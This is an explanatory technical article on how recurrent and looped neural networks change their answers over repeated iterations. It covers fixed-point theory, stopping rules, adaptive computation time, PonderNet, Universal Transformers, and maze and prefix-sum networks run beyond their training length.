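# Thinking time in recurrent networks: how answers change with more iterations, and when to stop

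## What it means for a network to keep computing, and to stop

A recurrent neural network applies the same computation repeatedly, each time to the previous result. Most neural networks today instead pass the input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and use the same number of layers for easy and hard inputs. A recurrent network can run for five rounds or five hundred on one question, with the same weights throughout, and its answer may change from round to round. So someone has to pick the round at which to take the answer, or build a mechanism that picks it.

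Researchers have built networks of this kind that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles, classify images, play games and generate text. The appeal is usually that if harder problems need only more rounds, not a bigger network, then a network trained on small problems might solve large ones, and it could run few rounds on easy problems and many on hard ones. Whether that happens depends on what the repeated computation does to the network's internal state in the long run. The mathematics for studying this is older than neural networks, and much of it applies even when the state is a single number.

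### The iterated network

Let x be the input and h(t) the state after t iterations, a vector or array of numbers that each iteration hands to the next. Two functions make up the network:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

y(t) = G(h(t))

F is the update, and one application of F is one iteration (also called a loop, step or tick). G is the readout, which can turn the current state into an answer y(t) after any iteration. Both functions keep the same weights at every iteration. The starting state h(0) can be all zeros, random noise or an initial encoding of the input.

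Because x is an input to F, it enters at every iteration, which is called input injection or recall. Some designs use x only to set h(0), so the state has to hold both the problem and the intermediate work. A drawback of these designs, according to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), is that the repeated layers can drift away from the input over many iterations.

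In older writing, "recurrent network" mostly means a network that reads a sequence. Its update is h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t+1)), with a new word or sound sample at each step, and the length of the sequence sets the number of steps. When the input is fixed, any change in the answer after the first iteration comes from computation alone, and there is no sequence length to set the number of iterations.

Language models can do both. They produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Nearly all of them are built from transformer layers. In each layer, every position in the text first takes in information from earlier positions, which is called attention, and then a small network processes each position separately. A looped transformer applies one block of these layers several times with the same weights, so it iterates within each prediction while also moving along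 the text. A model without loops can also spend more computation by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and each of its tokens becomes part of the input for the next. People can read a chain of thought, unlike the state h(t), which is a long list of numbers.

### Where the state can go

The sequence of states h(0), h(1), h(2), ... is called the trajectory. It may converge to a fixed point, a state h\* with F(h\*, x) = h\*. It may enter a limit cycle, repeating a set of states in the same order forever. It may drift, where it keeps moving by modest steps, or diverge, where its values grow without bound. It may also wander irregularly in a way that fits none of these descriptions.

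A single trained model can show several of these behaviours. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the language model Huginn, describes states that converge for many tokens, orbit for others, and drift steadily in one direction for a few. The behaviour also depends a good deal on the network's design. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on four-digit addition with four iterations, then ran them for longer. The way the models failed depended on where they applied normalisation, a rescaling that keeps numbers in range. When it was applied only inside the update, the state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. Applying it last kept the state bounded, but the state settled in places where the answers were poor.

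One condition leaves convergence as the only possibility. Suppose there is a number a below 1 such that, for any two states h and h′,

|F(h, x) − F(h′, x)| ≤ a · |h − h′|

Then F is a contraction: every iteration shrinks the distance between any two states to at most a times what it was. By a theorem that Stefan Banach stated in 1922, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and iteration approaches it from every starting state. (Reaching the same final state from any start is what papers on recurrent networks mean by path independence.)

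An error bound follows in a couple of lines. If the last iteration moved the state by s, the next moves it by at most a·s, the one after by at most a²·s, and so on. All those future moves together come to at most a/(1 − a) times s. Hence

distance to the fixed point ≤ a/(1 − a) × size of the last step

### Three examples with a single number

Starting from 0, the update h ← 0.5h + 1 gives the states 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the fixed point 2. Here a = 0.5, so a/(1 − a) = 1 and the remaining distance is at most the size of the last step. In this example the two are equal, so at 1.875 the last step was 0.125 and 0.125 remains. The state never reaches 2, which Driscoll and Braun treat as normal for the method. In *Fixed-point iteration*, they describe generating values in the hope that they converge, and stopping when satisfied.

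The update h ← −h + 2, again starting from 0, produces the states 0, 2, 0, 2, and so on forever. It has a fixed point at 1, but a equals 1, so the distance to that point never shrinks. If the readout is "is h above 1?", the answer is yes after an odd number of iterations and no after an even number. Extra iterations neither improve nor degrade the answer. Testing the system only at 10, 20 and 30 iterations would hide the alternation, because the answer would be "no" each time.

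The third update, h ← 0.99h + 0.02, is a contraction with its fixed point at 2, so the state eventually converges to 2. But if the state is at 1, the next iteration moves it by only 0.01, and a rule that stops when the change is small may well end the run there, while the state is still about 1 away from the fixed point. Suppose the readout is whether h is above 1.5. The answer is no at h = 1, stays no for the next 68 iterations, and changes to yes at the 69th, when h reaches about 1.5002. Watching the answer instead of the state would not have helped, because the answer is the same throughout those 68 iterations.

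The error bound accounts for this. When a = 0.99, the factor a/(1 − a) is 99, so a last step of 0.01 can leave a remaining distance of up to 0.99. *Quantitative fixed-point theorems with verifiable hypotheses* (2026) gives a matching stopping rule, in which the current state is guaranteed to lie within ε of the fixed point once the next step would be at most (1 − a)·ε. For ε = 0.1, this threshold is 0.05 when a is 0.5 and 0.001 when a is 0.99, so no single threshold suits both.

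The value of a is unknown for a trained network, but one can estimate it during the run from how fast the steps shrink. *Extended Weakly Contractive, Kannan, and Geraghty Mappings* (2026) shows that the bound with an estimated factor is valid only if all later steps keep shrinking at least that fast. This may fail, since steps can shrink quickly for twenty iterations and then more slowly.

When the state has many components, the closest counterpart to a is the spectral radius, roughly the factor by which each linear update stretches or shrinks a small displacement in the long run. If it is below 1, displacements die out. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 0.45 to 0.52 for the linear part of the update in three language models that other researchers had converted to loop their layers. In the paper's analysis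 of such designs, removing input injection makes the value exactly 1, as in the alternating example above. These results apply to a linear approximation. A nonlinear update can have several fixed points, each of which attracts the states near it.

### Networks whose output is a fixed point

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that networks with the same weights in every layer tend towards a fixed point as layers are added, with each extra layer contributing less. They defined a network directly by this fixed point. A deep equilibrium model has no layer count. It passes on a state h\* that satisfies h\* = F(h\*, x), and any method of finding h\* is acceptable. Instead of iterating F, they solved F(h, x) − h = 0 with Broyden's method, a standard root-finding procedure, and stopped when the left-hand side was smaller than a tolerance or the procedure reached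 a cap on iterations.

The gain was that training needed less memory. Normally a computer has to store every intermediate state to work out how each weight affected the result. At a fixed point, it can use the implicit function theorem to work this out from h\* alone, so memory use does not grow with depth. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, memory use fell by up to 88%, and language-modelling accuracy was about the same as that of comparable layered networks or slightly better.

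In principle, then, the number of iterations affects only the precision of the answer. In practice, some of the old problem remains. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the iterations needed to reach the fixed point depend on the contraction rate and the difficulty of the input, so hard inputs would probably be the first to reach the iteration cap. The original models also did not guarantee a unique equilibrium. *Deep Equilibrium Based Neural Operators for Steady-State PDEs* (2023) attributes that guarantee to a later formulation by Winston and Kolter. It is also unclear whether finding the equilibrium is worth the computation, because in the vision experiments of *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023), ordinary networks with shared weights could beat deep equilibrium models on both computation and accuracy.

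A more basic difficulty is that a network can settle at a fixed point that gives a wrong answer, or give a correct answer without settling. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 4,320 Sudoku puzzles that a small recursive solver still failed after very long runs. In 239 of them, the state had almost stopped moving. The researchers added random noise to those states, up to noise as large as the state itself, and ran 64 more iterations. Every trial ended with the same wrong answer. In another 4,073 failures, the state was still moving irregularly, so a convergence test would never have ended the run. The researchers also show puzzles from other tasks where the state kept moving but the final answer was correct. These examples were hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of how common such cases are.

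### Rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of iterations. Bai and colleagues remark that almost all networks with shared weights are trained and run with a predetermined number of layers, partly because memory is limited. Every input then gets the same number of iterations, whether or not it needs them all, so the amount of computation is predictable.

A convergence rule ends the run when the state or the output has nearly stopped changing. The Huginn experiments used the output, stopping once the difference between two successive probability distributions over the next token (their KL divergence) fell below 5 × 10⁻⁴. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses the state, and counts a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per iteration for the rest of the observed run. Because this definition depends on later iterations, it can't be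 used during a run to decide when to stop.

A confidence rule ends the run when the readout gives enough probability to one answer. It is only as good as the match between those probabilities and the network's actual accuracy. The remaining approach is to learn the rule. Designers add a small trained output, called a halting unit, whose value after each iteration determines whether to stop. A halting unit can in principle detect signs of completion that no simple threshold would catch, but it can also learn signs that hold only for the training problems.

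Any of these can stop too early, before a wrong answer has become right, or too late. Stopping too late always wastes computation. If the trajectory converges to a correct answer, that waste is the only harm. Otherwise, a correct answer may become wrong, which is called overthinking. Shi and colleagues ran their solver for far more iterations than usual and returned the answer with the highest halting score. This raised accuracy from 86.0% to 98.1% on Sudoku but lowered it from 91.6% to 85.1% on a set of hard mazes. When a perfect checker selected the answer instead, maze accuracy stayed at 91.6%, so the extra iterations had produced essentially no new solutions, and selecting by halting score had replaced some correct answers with incorrect ones.

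### What one more computation is worth

We can compare these with an ideal rule from metareasoning, the study of how a reasoner should decide what to compute and for how long: continue as long as the expected gain from further computation outweighs the time and other resources it takes. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to work by Matheson and by I. J. Good in 1968, and then to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who used it around 1990 to control search in Othello.

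Anytime algorithms, studied in a related field, have some answer ready at every moment and tend to have a better one later. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for controlling them. The field distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped at any time, from contract algorithms, which need the stopping time in advance and are guaranteed to give a good answer only then. An iterated network looks interruptible because its readout works after any iteration. But if training scored only the answer at iteration 16, the network is probably more like a contract algorithm.

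Hay and colleagues formalize the ideal stopping rule for a choice among options of uncertain value. Each computation brings some evidence and reduces the total value by c. A reasoner that stops after N computations and takes the option that then looks best gets that option's expected value minus c·N. They prove that the best policy eventually stops with probability one, and that the average number of computations it performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The number in an individual case need not have an upper limit, because the evidence can keep cancelling out, so a fixed cap would cut such cases off.

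Computing the best policy is usually too hard, so a natural shortcut is to estimate what one more computation would gain and stop if that is less than c. An example from the same paper shows how this rule can stop too early. Option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and each computation simulates B once. Suppose the first simulation is a success, which raises B's expected success rate to 5/9 and puts it ahead of A. A second success would keep B ahead, and a failure would only bring it level with A, so one more simulation cannot improve the decision and the rule stops. But two failures in a row would lower B's expected rate to 4/9, making A the better choice by 1/18. This has a probability of 2/9, so the option of continuing is worth 1/81, or about 0.012, before subtracting c for each simulation. Continuing is therefore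 worthwhile whenever c is less than roughly 0.0085.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best policy continues too, so in their setting the rule can err only by stopping too early. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the rule is optimal when each computation helps less than the one before, and computes too little otherwise. It computes too little in the third scalar example. For the question "is h above 1.5?", the one-step gain is zero 68 times in a row, and then the whole gain comes in a single step.

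This theory leaves out the possibility that more iterations will make a network's answer worse. A reasoner who updates correctly on evidence never expects more evidence to worsen its choices, so its expected gain from continuing is never negative before subtracting the time and compute used. But another iteration of a trained network can overwrite a right answer, so the expected gain can be negative even without that subtraction.

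The gain from further iterations also has to be estimated, since the right answer is unknown during use. One way is to run the network on many problems with known answers and record how accuracy varies with the number of iterations. That curve is an average, and a particular input may be far from it. Research on anytime algorithms faced the same problem. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* proposes checking progress during the run when the rate of improvement is uncertain, taking into account how well the monitor can judge the quality of the current solution. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* drops the advance measurements and predicts the rest of the curve for each problem from the part of the run already completed.

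## Learned halting: adaptive computation time and PonderNet

A network can also learn when to stop during the same training that teaches it the answers. Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed a halting neuron in 2012, according to *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024). His network stopped once the neuron's activation crossed a threshold, but training could not calculate how a different stopping time would have changed the error. Graves (2016) found an approximate way to do this in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, so gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error) could train the halting unit along with the rest of the network. Many later halting units derive from his method, adaptive computation time (ACT).

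### How adaptive computation time works

Graves used networks that read a sequence and normally apply the update once to each item. With ACT, they can apply it several times to an item before moving to the next. The network receives the item again at every iteration, along with a flag that marks the first iteration.

After iteration n on an item, the halting unit turns the state h(n) into a single number:

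λ(n) = σ(w · h(n) + b)

Here w and b are learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps a running sum of these halting values and stops at the first iteration N for which

λ(1) + λ(2) + ... + λ(N) ≥ 1 − ε

Graves set ε to 0.01. Without ε, no network could stop after a single iteration, because the output of a sigmoid is always below 1.

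Each iteration before the last then gets its halting value as its weight, and the last gets the remainder, R = 1 − (λ(1) + ... + λ(N−1)), so that the weights sum to 1. The network's output for the item is the weighted average of the N outputs, and the state it carries to the next item is the weighted average of the N states.

Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The running sum is 0.2, then 0.7, then 1.1. The network stops after three iterations because 1.1 exceeds 0.99. The remainder is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

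The network's answer is therefore a weighted average, and it may differ from the answer that any single iteration would give. Suppose the readout scores three options, A, B and C. The first and third iterations score them 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the second scores them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. If the second iteration has half the total weight, the weighted averages are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, so the network answers B even though no iteration ranks B first.

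Averaging makes sense only if a point halfway between two states also means something halfway between them. Graves argued that this was a mild assumption, since neural representations often behave roughly linearly. He also expected the weight to concentrate on one iteration as training went on, which would make the averaging irrelevant. The second expectation did not hold up well in Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*. They took image classifiers trained with a version of ACT and replaced the averaging with a simpler rule: stop as soon as one halting value exceeds 0.5, and use that iteration's result. Accuracy fell by at least 5%, so the weight must still have been spread over several iterations. (In the example above, none of the three values exceeds 0.5, so this rule would not have stopped by the third iteration at all.)

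### The ponder cost

Left alone, Graves thought, a network would tend to iterate for as long as possible, because that puts off making errors. So he added a penalty. The ponder cost of an item is N + R, which is 3.3 in the example, and training minimises

prediction error + τ × total ponder cost

where τ is a number that the designer picks to set the price of computation relative to error.

The ponder cost includes R because N is a whole number. A tiny change in the weights almost always leaves N the same, so N alone gives gradient descent no useful gradient. R does change with the weights. If λ(1) rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the remainder falls to 0.2 and the ponder cost to 3.2. Training on the penalty therefore raises the early halting values, and eventually their sum reaches the threshold one iteration sooner.

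The ponder cost jumps when the number of iterations, N, changes. If λ(1) stays at 0.2 and λ(2) rises to just below 0.79, the network still needs a third iteration, the remainder R is about 0.01, and the ponder cost is about 3.01. At 0.79, the sum reaches 0.99 after two iterations, so N is 2, the remainder is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the ponder cost is 2.8. An early version of Graves's paper described the ponder cost as smooth, until colleagues pointed out these jumps. He chose to ignore them, treating N as a constant and reducing R everywhere. This worked well enough in practice, but the gradient doesn't account for the drop in ponder cost from saving a whole iteration.

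Graves also tried treating the halting values as probabilities and penalising the expected number of iterations, which is smooth, but the networks learned to keep this penalty low without stopping early. They set the first halting value just under the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and then raised one at the iteration where they stopped. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at iteration 10, the expected number of iterations is only about 1.2, although the network carries out all ten. The tenth output then has a weight of about 0.02 in the average, but the networks made its numbers so large that it still dominated.

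### What Graves found

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and on text. For each value of τ, he trained 20 networks from different random starting weights. On the artificial tasks, he counted an output sequence as wrong if it contained any mistake. His networks without ACT ran exactly one iteration per item, which became important later.

In the parity task, the network received a list of 64 numbers all at once and had to report whether the number of ones was odd. Between 1 and 64 of the numbers were 1 or −1, and the rest were 0. Without ACT, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and τ at 0.03 or lower, the mean error was below 5%. At intermediate values of τ, the number of iterations grew roughly linearly with the number of nonzero entries. Some networks with a very low τ used far more iterations when there were more than about 32 nonzero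 entries, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient algorithm.

The logic task required the network to apply a chain of one to ten logic gates to a pair of bits and carry the result over to the next item. ACT reduced the error from about 20% to almost zero for τ up to 0.01. The number of iterations followed difficulty less closely here: some networks used more than ten on a single gate, and the count rose gradually only from five gates to ten. In the addition task, the network kept a running total of up to five numbers with up to five digits each. ACT networks solved it perfectly at every τ that Graves tried. The most efficient ones used close to one extra iteration per extra digit, as expected from the addition method taught in school.

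Graves acknowledged that these three tasks favoured ACT, because they put a sequential problem into single inputs that the network then had to separate into steps. For sorting, he gave the network 2 to 15 numbers one at a time. With ACT, the error fell from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation.

On Wikipedia text, where the networks predicted the next character, ACT made little difference to the error. The networks used more iterations at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, but no extra iterations on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict even with more computation. *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computational Time* (2018) also reported only marginal benefits from ACT over ordinary recurrent networks.

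Results depended heavily on τ, which Graves listed as a weakness of the method. If τ was too high, networks went back to one iteration and behaved as if they had no halting unit. If it was very low, the amount of computation varied widely between networks trained the same way. The right range also depended on the task. Parity networks did well at 0.03, logic networks needed about 0.01 or less, and addition networks learned from fewer examples when τ was higher.

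### Halting as a probability

ACT uses its halting distribution only as a set of weights, which causes both the jumps and the blending. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov used it as a probability distribution over when to stop. Their model stops at one iteration, with a probability that depends on the halting values, and outputs that iteration's result. A prior (a distribution fixed in advance) favours short runs, and the expected number of iterations, which changes smoothly, replaces the ponder cost.

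Training through a yes-or-no choice is then difficult. One standard method, REINFORCE, makes random choices and reinforces those that turn out well. Figurnov and colleagues preferred an alternative that replaces each choice during training with a number that is usually close to 0 or 1. With 1,344 halting decisions per image, REINFORCE's gradient estimates varied about a hundred times as much as the alternative's. The group's models matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy, and they kept nearly all of their accuracy when they simply stopped at the first halting value above 0.5.

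Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, applied a similar idea to recurrent networks and changed what the training rewards. In PonderNet, λ(n) is the probability of stopping at iteration n if the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping there is

p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × ... × (1 − λ(n−1))

PonderNet instead treats the halting values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 as the probability of stopping after each iteration, given that the network has not already stopped. The network stops after the first iteration with probability 0.2, after the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and after the third with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. With probability 0.24 it continues past the third. After training, the network makes a random draw after each iteration to decide whether to stop, so two runs on the same input can stop at different points and give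 different answers.

The training loss is

p(1) × error(1) + p(2) × error(2) + ... + β × KL(p, geometric prior)

PonderNet compares each iteration's answer with the correct one, while ACT averages the answers first and then computes a single error. In the example with options A, B and C, if B is correct, ACT counts the blend as correct, while PonderNet would count every iteration's answer as wrong. Computing separate errors also closes the loophole that Graves found, because making a late output very large does not change the errors of the earlier iterations, which carry most of the weight.

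The last term measures how far p is from a geometric distribution, which results from stopping with the same probability λp at every iteration. The mean of this distribution is about 1/λp, so setting λp to 0.1 means expecting about ten iterations in advance. β sets the weight of the term. Unlike a plain time penalty, the term encourages the network to keep some probability on every possible stopping point, so that training also explores longer and shorter runs. The designer can set λp by guessing a reasonable number of iterations, whereas τ can't be interpreted this way.

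On Graves's parity task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer iterations. It solved the task at every λp tested except 0.9, which corresponds to a prior of roughly one iteration. With a prior of ten iterations, it settled at about three. ACT solved the task at only a few of the 20 values of τ that Banino and colleagues tried, and its results varied a good deal between random starts.

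They then tested extrapolation. The input lists now had 96 entries, of which 1 to 48 were nonzero in training and 49 to 96 in the test. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT stayed at chance. PonderNet's average rose to about five iterations, nearly twice as many as on lists like those in training. Learned halting is attractive because it can behave this way, giving harder inputs more iterations and keeping the answers right. But they compared PonderNet's accuracy only with ACT's. A network trained with PonderNet's loss and then run for a fixed five iterations might have done as well, since the loss trains the answers at many different stopping points.

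On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, PonderNet also needed fewer steps than ACT (1,658 compared with 10,161). Both methods solved all 20 tasks, and the difference between their average errors, 0.15% for PonderNet and 0.29% for ACT, was well within the spread between runs. A practical drawback of PonderNet is that its training computation grows exponentially with the number of halting modules chained together, rather than linearly as with ACT, because training must compute a separate error for each combination of stopping points.

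### Halting each position separately

Banino and colleagues recommended one stopping time for the whole input, whereas earlier designs had given each part its own. In *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016) attached a halting unit to every position in an image. When the sum at a position reached the threshold, the network stopped computing there and copied the position's last values forward so that neighbouring positions could still use them. These networks put more computation into regions that looked like objects, and were more accurate than fixed-depth networks that used the same amount of computation. However, their layers had separate weights, which caused a problem that Graves had not faced. Layers near the end rarely ran, so they received little training, which in turn kept the network from learning to use them.

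The ACT model in the bAbI comparison was the Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer that Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Universal Transformers*. In one version, each position in the text has its own ACT halting unit. Once a position halts, the network copies its state unchanged to each following iteration until all positions have halted or the run reaches the maximum number of iterations. Other positions can still attend to the halted position. A later experiment with finite-state machines tested this freezing directly.

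The code in the paper's appendix differs from this description. When a position halts, the code freezes its accumulated average, which becomes the final output, but at every iteration it still updates the working state that other positions attend to. Implementing the rule from the text therefore produces a somewhat different model from copying the code.

On bAbI, the average number of iterations rose with the number of facts needed for the answer, from 2.3 for one fact to 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. In the three-fact stories, many positions halted after one or two iterations, probably because these stories were longer and most of their sentences were irrelevant. Halting slightly improved accuracy on several of the smaller tasks but made machine translation slightly worse.

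### The fixed-repeat control

Graves had compared networks that could iterate many times with networks that could iterate once, so the improvement might have come just from having more iterations, rather than from choosing their number for each input. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) separated these effects using a control called Repeat-RNN. It applies the update a fixed number of times to each item and passes on the last state, with no halting unit and no averaging.

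A network with a fixed number of repeats did as well as ACT or better. On parity, two repeats were enough, and the network reached 98% accuracy after 22,000 training steps. The fastest ACT network took 53,000 steps and used 1.81 iterations on average, close to the fixed two. On addition, three repeats solved the task. The best ACT network used 5.08 iterations on average and took 899,000 training steps, compared with 514,000 for a network with five fixed repeats. ACT therefore didn't shorten training on either task, and it saved iterations only on parity, where the saving was too small to be useful.

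Someone still has to choose the number of repeats. Two were enough for parity but not for addition, and too many made training unstable. This is a weak argument for ACT, because someone has to choose τ as well. In the same experiments, ACT failed on addition at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, and succeeded only at values in between. Fojo and colleagues considered τ the less intuitive of the two settings.

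Stronger evidence for ACT comes from tasks where a fixed number of iterations did worse. In *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With ACT, it took five iterations on average and was correct 82.7% of the time. Fixed runs of two, four and eight iterations were correct 76.2%, 81.7% and 81.0% of the time. ACT's advantage over four iterations was therefore one percentage point. The researchers attribute a similar gain on their validation data to ACT's averaging, which a fixed run could also use. They also show a case of overthinking, where the model would have been right after one iteration but was wrong when it stopped.

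Dehghani and colleagues ran a more careful check on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. Their adaptive model averaged 8.2 iterations and their best fixed model had used six, so they trained two more fixed models, with eight and nine. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct word more probability, was 142 for the adaptive model and 202 and 239 for the two new ones. This large gap can't be due to the average number of iterations. But the models got nearly the same share of words right, 19% for the adaptive model and 18% and 17% for the others, and on ordinary passages their perplexities barely differed. Dehghani and colleagues suggested that halting worked as a regulariser, meaning that it constrained training in a helpful way. If so, the benefit did not come from matching the computation to the difficulty of each passage.

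A much later comparison supports the same conclusion. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) trained a one-layer Universal Transformer on very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 16 extra vectors as working memory and at most 18 iterations. Over three random starts, ACT solved an average of 56.9% of the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Always using 18 iterations gave 53.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, although the best single network, at 63.4%, was one of these fixed ones. Without a time penalty, ACT used an average of 17 iterations, so it hardly stopped early, and Sapunov attributes its steadier results to averaging across iterations. The evidence that halting saves computation was stronger. When Sapunov gradually phased in a time penalty, ACT used about a third fewer iterations and accuracy stayed at 57.0%.

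Some of ACT's poor reputation may also come from how people initialized the halting unit. Graves set its bias b to 1 to prevent very long runs early in training. This makes the first halting values about 0.73, so the network stops after two iterations. A bias of 0 gives values of 0.5, which also stop the network after two. Starting from a bias of 0, only 4 of Sapunov's 13 networks learned to iterate long enough to solve many puzzles. A bias of −3 gives values of about 0.05, which would take 21 iterations to reach the threshold, so the network starts out using all 18 available iterations and has to learn to stop earlier. With that start, all nine networks with 8, 16 or 32 memory vectors learned the task. (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov had used −3 in 2017 so that their image networks would keep using their last layers.) The penalty could still undo the benefit of this start. In the one run where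 Sapunov applied the penalty at full strength from the beginning, the network stopped after 3.7 iterations on average and solved 3.8% of the puzzles.

Even with the gradual penalty, the network seems to have learned to stop too soon. When Sapunov ran one of the networks trained that way for 64 iterations, it solved 52% of the puzzles at the end of its training range, 66% at iteration 36 and 64% at iteration 64.

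## Maze and prefix-sum networks run for longer than they were trained

Sapunov's Sudoku network happened to do better when it ran for more iterations than it had in training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues had deliberately sought this effect. They trained recurrent networks on small problems with a fixed number of iterations and no halting unit, then tested them on larger problems with more iterations. A network that had learned a procedure it could repeat as often as necessary should solve problems larger than any in its training data, which is known as easy-to-hard generalisation.

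### Small problems in training, larger ones in the test

Each layer of these convolutional networks computes a new value for every position from that position and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere, so the networks accept inputs of any size. One iteration consisted of four such layers, so information could travel at most four positions per iteration. A larger problem therefore needs more iterations just for its far ends to affect each other.

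In the prefix-sum task, the network receives a string of bits and must report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 has the answer 1, 1, 0, 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested on strings of 40 and 44. With 11 iterations in both training and testing, the recurrent networks solved 35% of the 40-bit strings, and ordinary layered networks of the same depth solved 23%. With more iterations at test time, the recurrent networks solved over 90% of the longer strings. The layered networks, even with up to 528 layers, never solved more than 53% of the 40-bit strings or 27% of the 44-bit strings.

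The mazes were small images, and an answer counted as correct only if it marked exactly the right path. After training on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels with 20 iterations, the networks solved about half of the 13×13 mazes. Five more iterations raised this to over 70%.

The third task was to find the best move in a chess position. The researchers trained networks on 600,000 puzzles with low difficulty ratings and tested them on harder ones, where extra iterations gave only a modest gain. The board stays the same size in harder puzzles. The ratings come from how human players fared on each puzzle, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged that these ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs.

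For all of these recurrent results, the researchers took the answer from the iteration at which the readout was most confident. This confidence rule doesn't require knowing the right answer, so anyone using such a network could apply it.

### One maze, iteration by iteration

The maze readout gives every pixel a probability of lying on the path, so we can watch the answer form. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an example from a network trained with six iterations. At iteration 4, the output contains two routes leading away from the start. Over the next few iterations, the probabilities rise along the true path and fall elsewhere, and at iteration 7 the output matches the solution. It is still correct at iteration 8, but at iteration 9 a few pixels flip and the answer is wrong again.

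For this maze, the network's answer is correct only at iterations seven and eight, so a fixed count of six would stop too early and nine would stop too late. The confidence rule works only if confidence peaks during those two iterations. In the prefix-sum networks, the answer settled in order from the start of the string to the end, much as it would for a person working from left to right.

On problems of the training size, extra iterations lowered these networks' accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Accuracy fell much further when Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, ran similar networks for longer on somewhat larger problems, an effect they called overthinking. Accuracy peaked at 86% around iteration 40 on 13×13 mazes and at 95% around iteration 42 on 48-bit strings, then collapsed in both cases.

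### Input injection and the progressive loss

In these networks, the input set only the starting state. Bansal and colleagues suspected that imperfect updates distorted the state's copy of the maze over many iterations. Their first remedy was input injection, which used an added convolutional layer to merge the original input with the state.

The other remedy was a new training loss. Let m be the largest number of iterations in training, which was 30 in their main experiments. For each batch of problems, the procedure draws a random number n between 0 and m − 1, and then a random number k between 1 and m − n. It runs n iterations without recording them for gradient descent, runs k more that it does record, and compares the resulting answer with the correct one. The error is the progressive loss. It also runs all m iterations from the normal start, and training minimises

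(1 − α) × error after the full run + α × progressive loss

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks.

Suppose the network runs for n = 12 iterations without recording gradients, then for k = 5 more with gradients recorded. The state after iteration 12 may be half finished or already damaged, and training adjusts the weights only according to how well the last five iterations improve it. Because the recorded iterations can begin anywhere, a behaviour that helps only at, say, iteration 5 is of little use. This part of the loss also can't reward the early iterations for preparing a state that suits the later ones, because no gradient flows back past iteration 12.

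Bansal and colleagues tested each remedy alone and both together. Their best accuracies follow, with the iteration at which each occurred in brackets.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, separate weights | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, neither remedy | 0% | 0% | 78.8% (32) |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3% (171) | 0% | 82.3% (43) |
| Input injection only | 96.2% (466) | 82.7% (999) | 82.1% (29) |
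| Both | 97.1% (237) | 97.3% (984) | 82.7% (57) |

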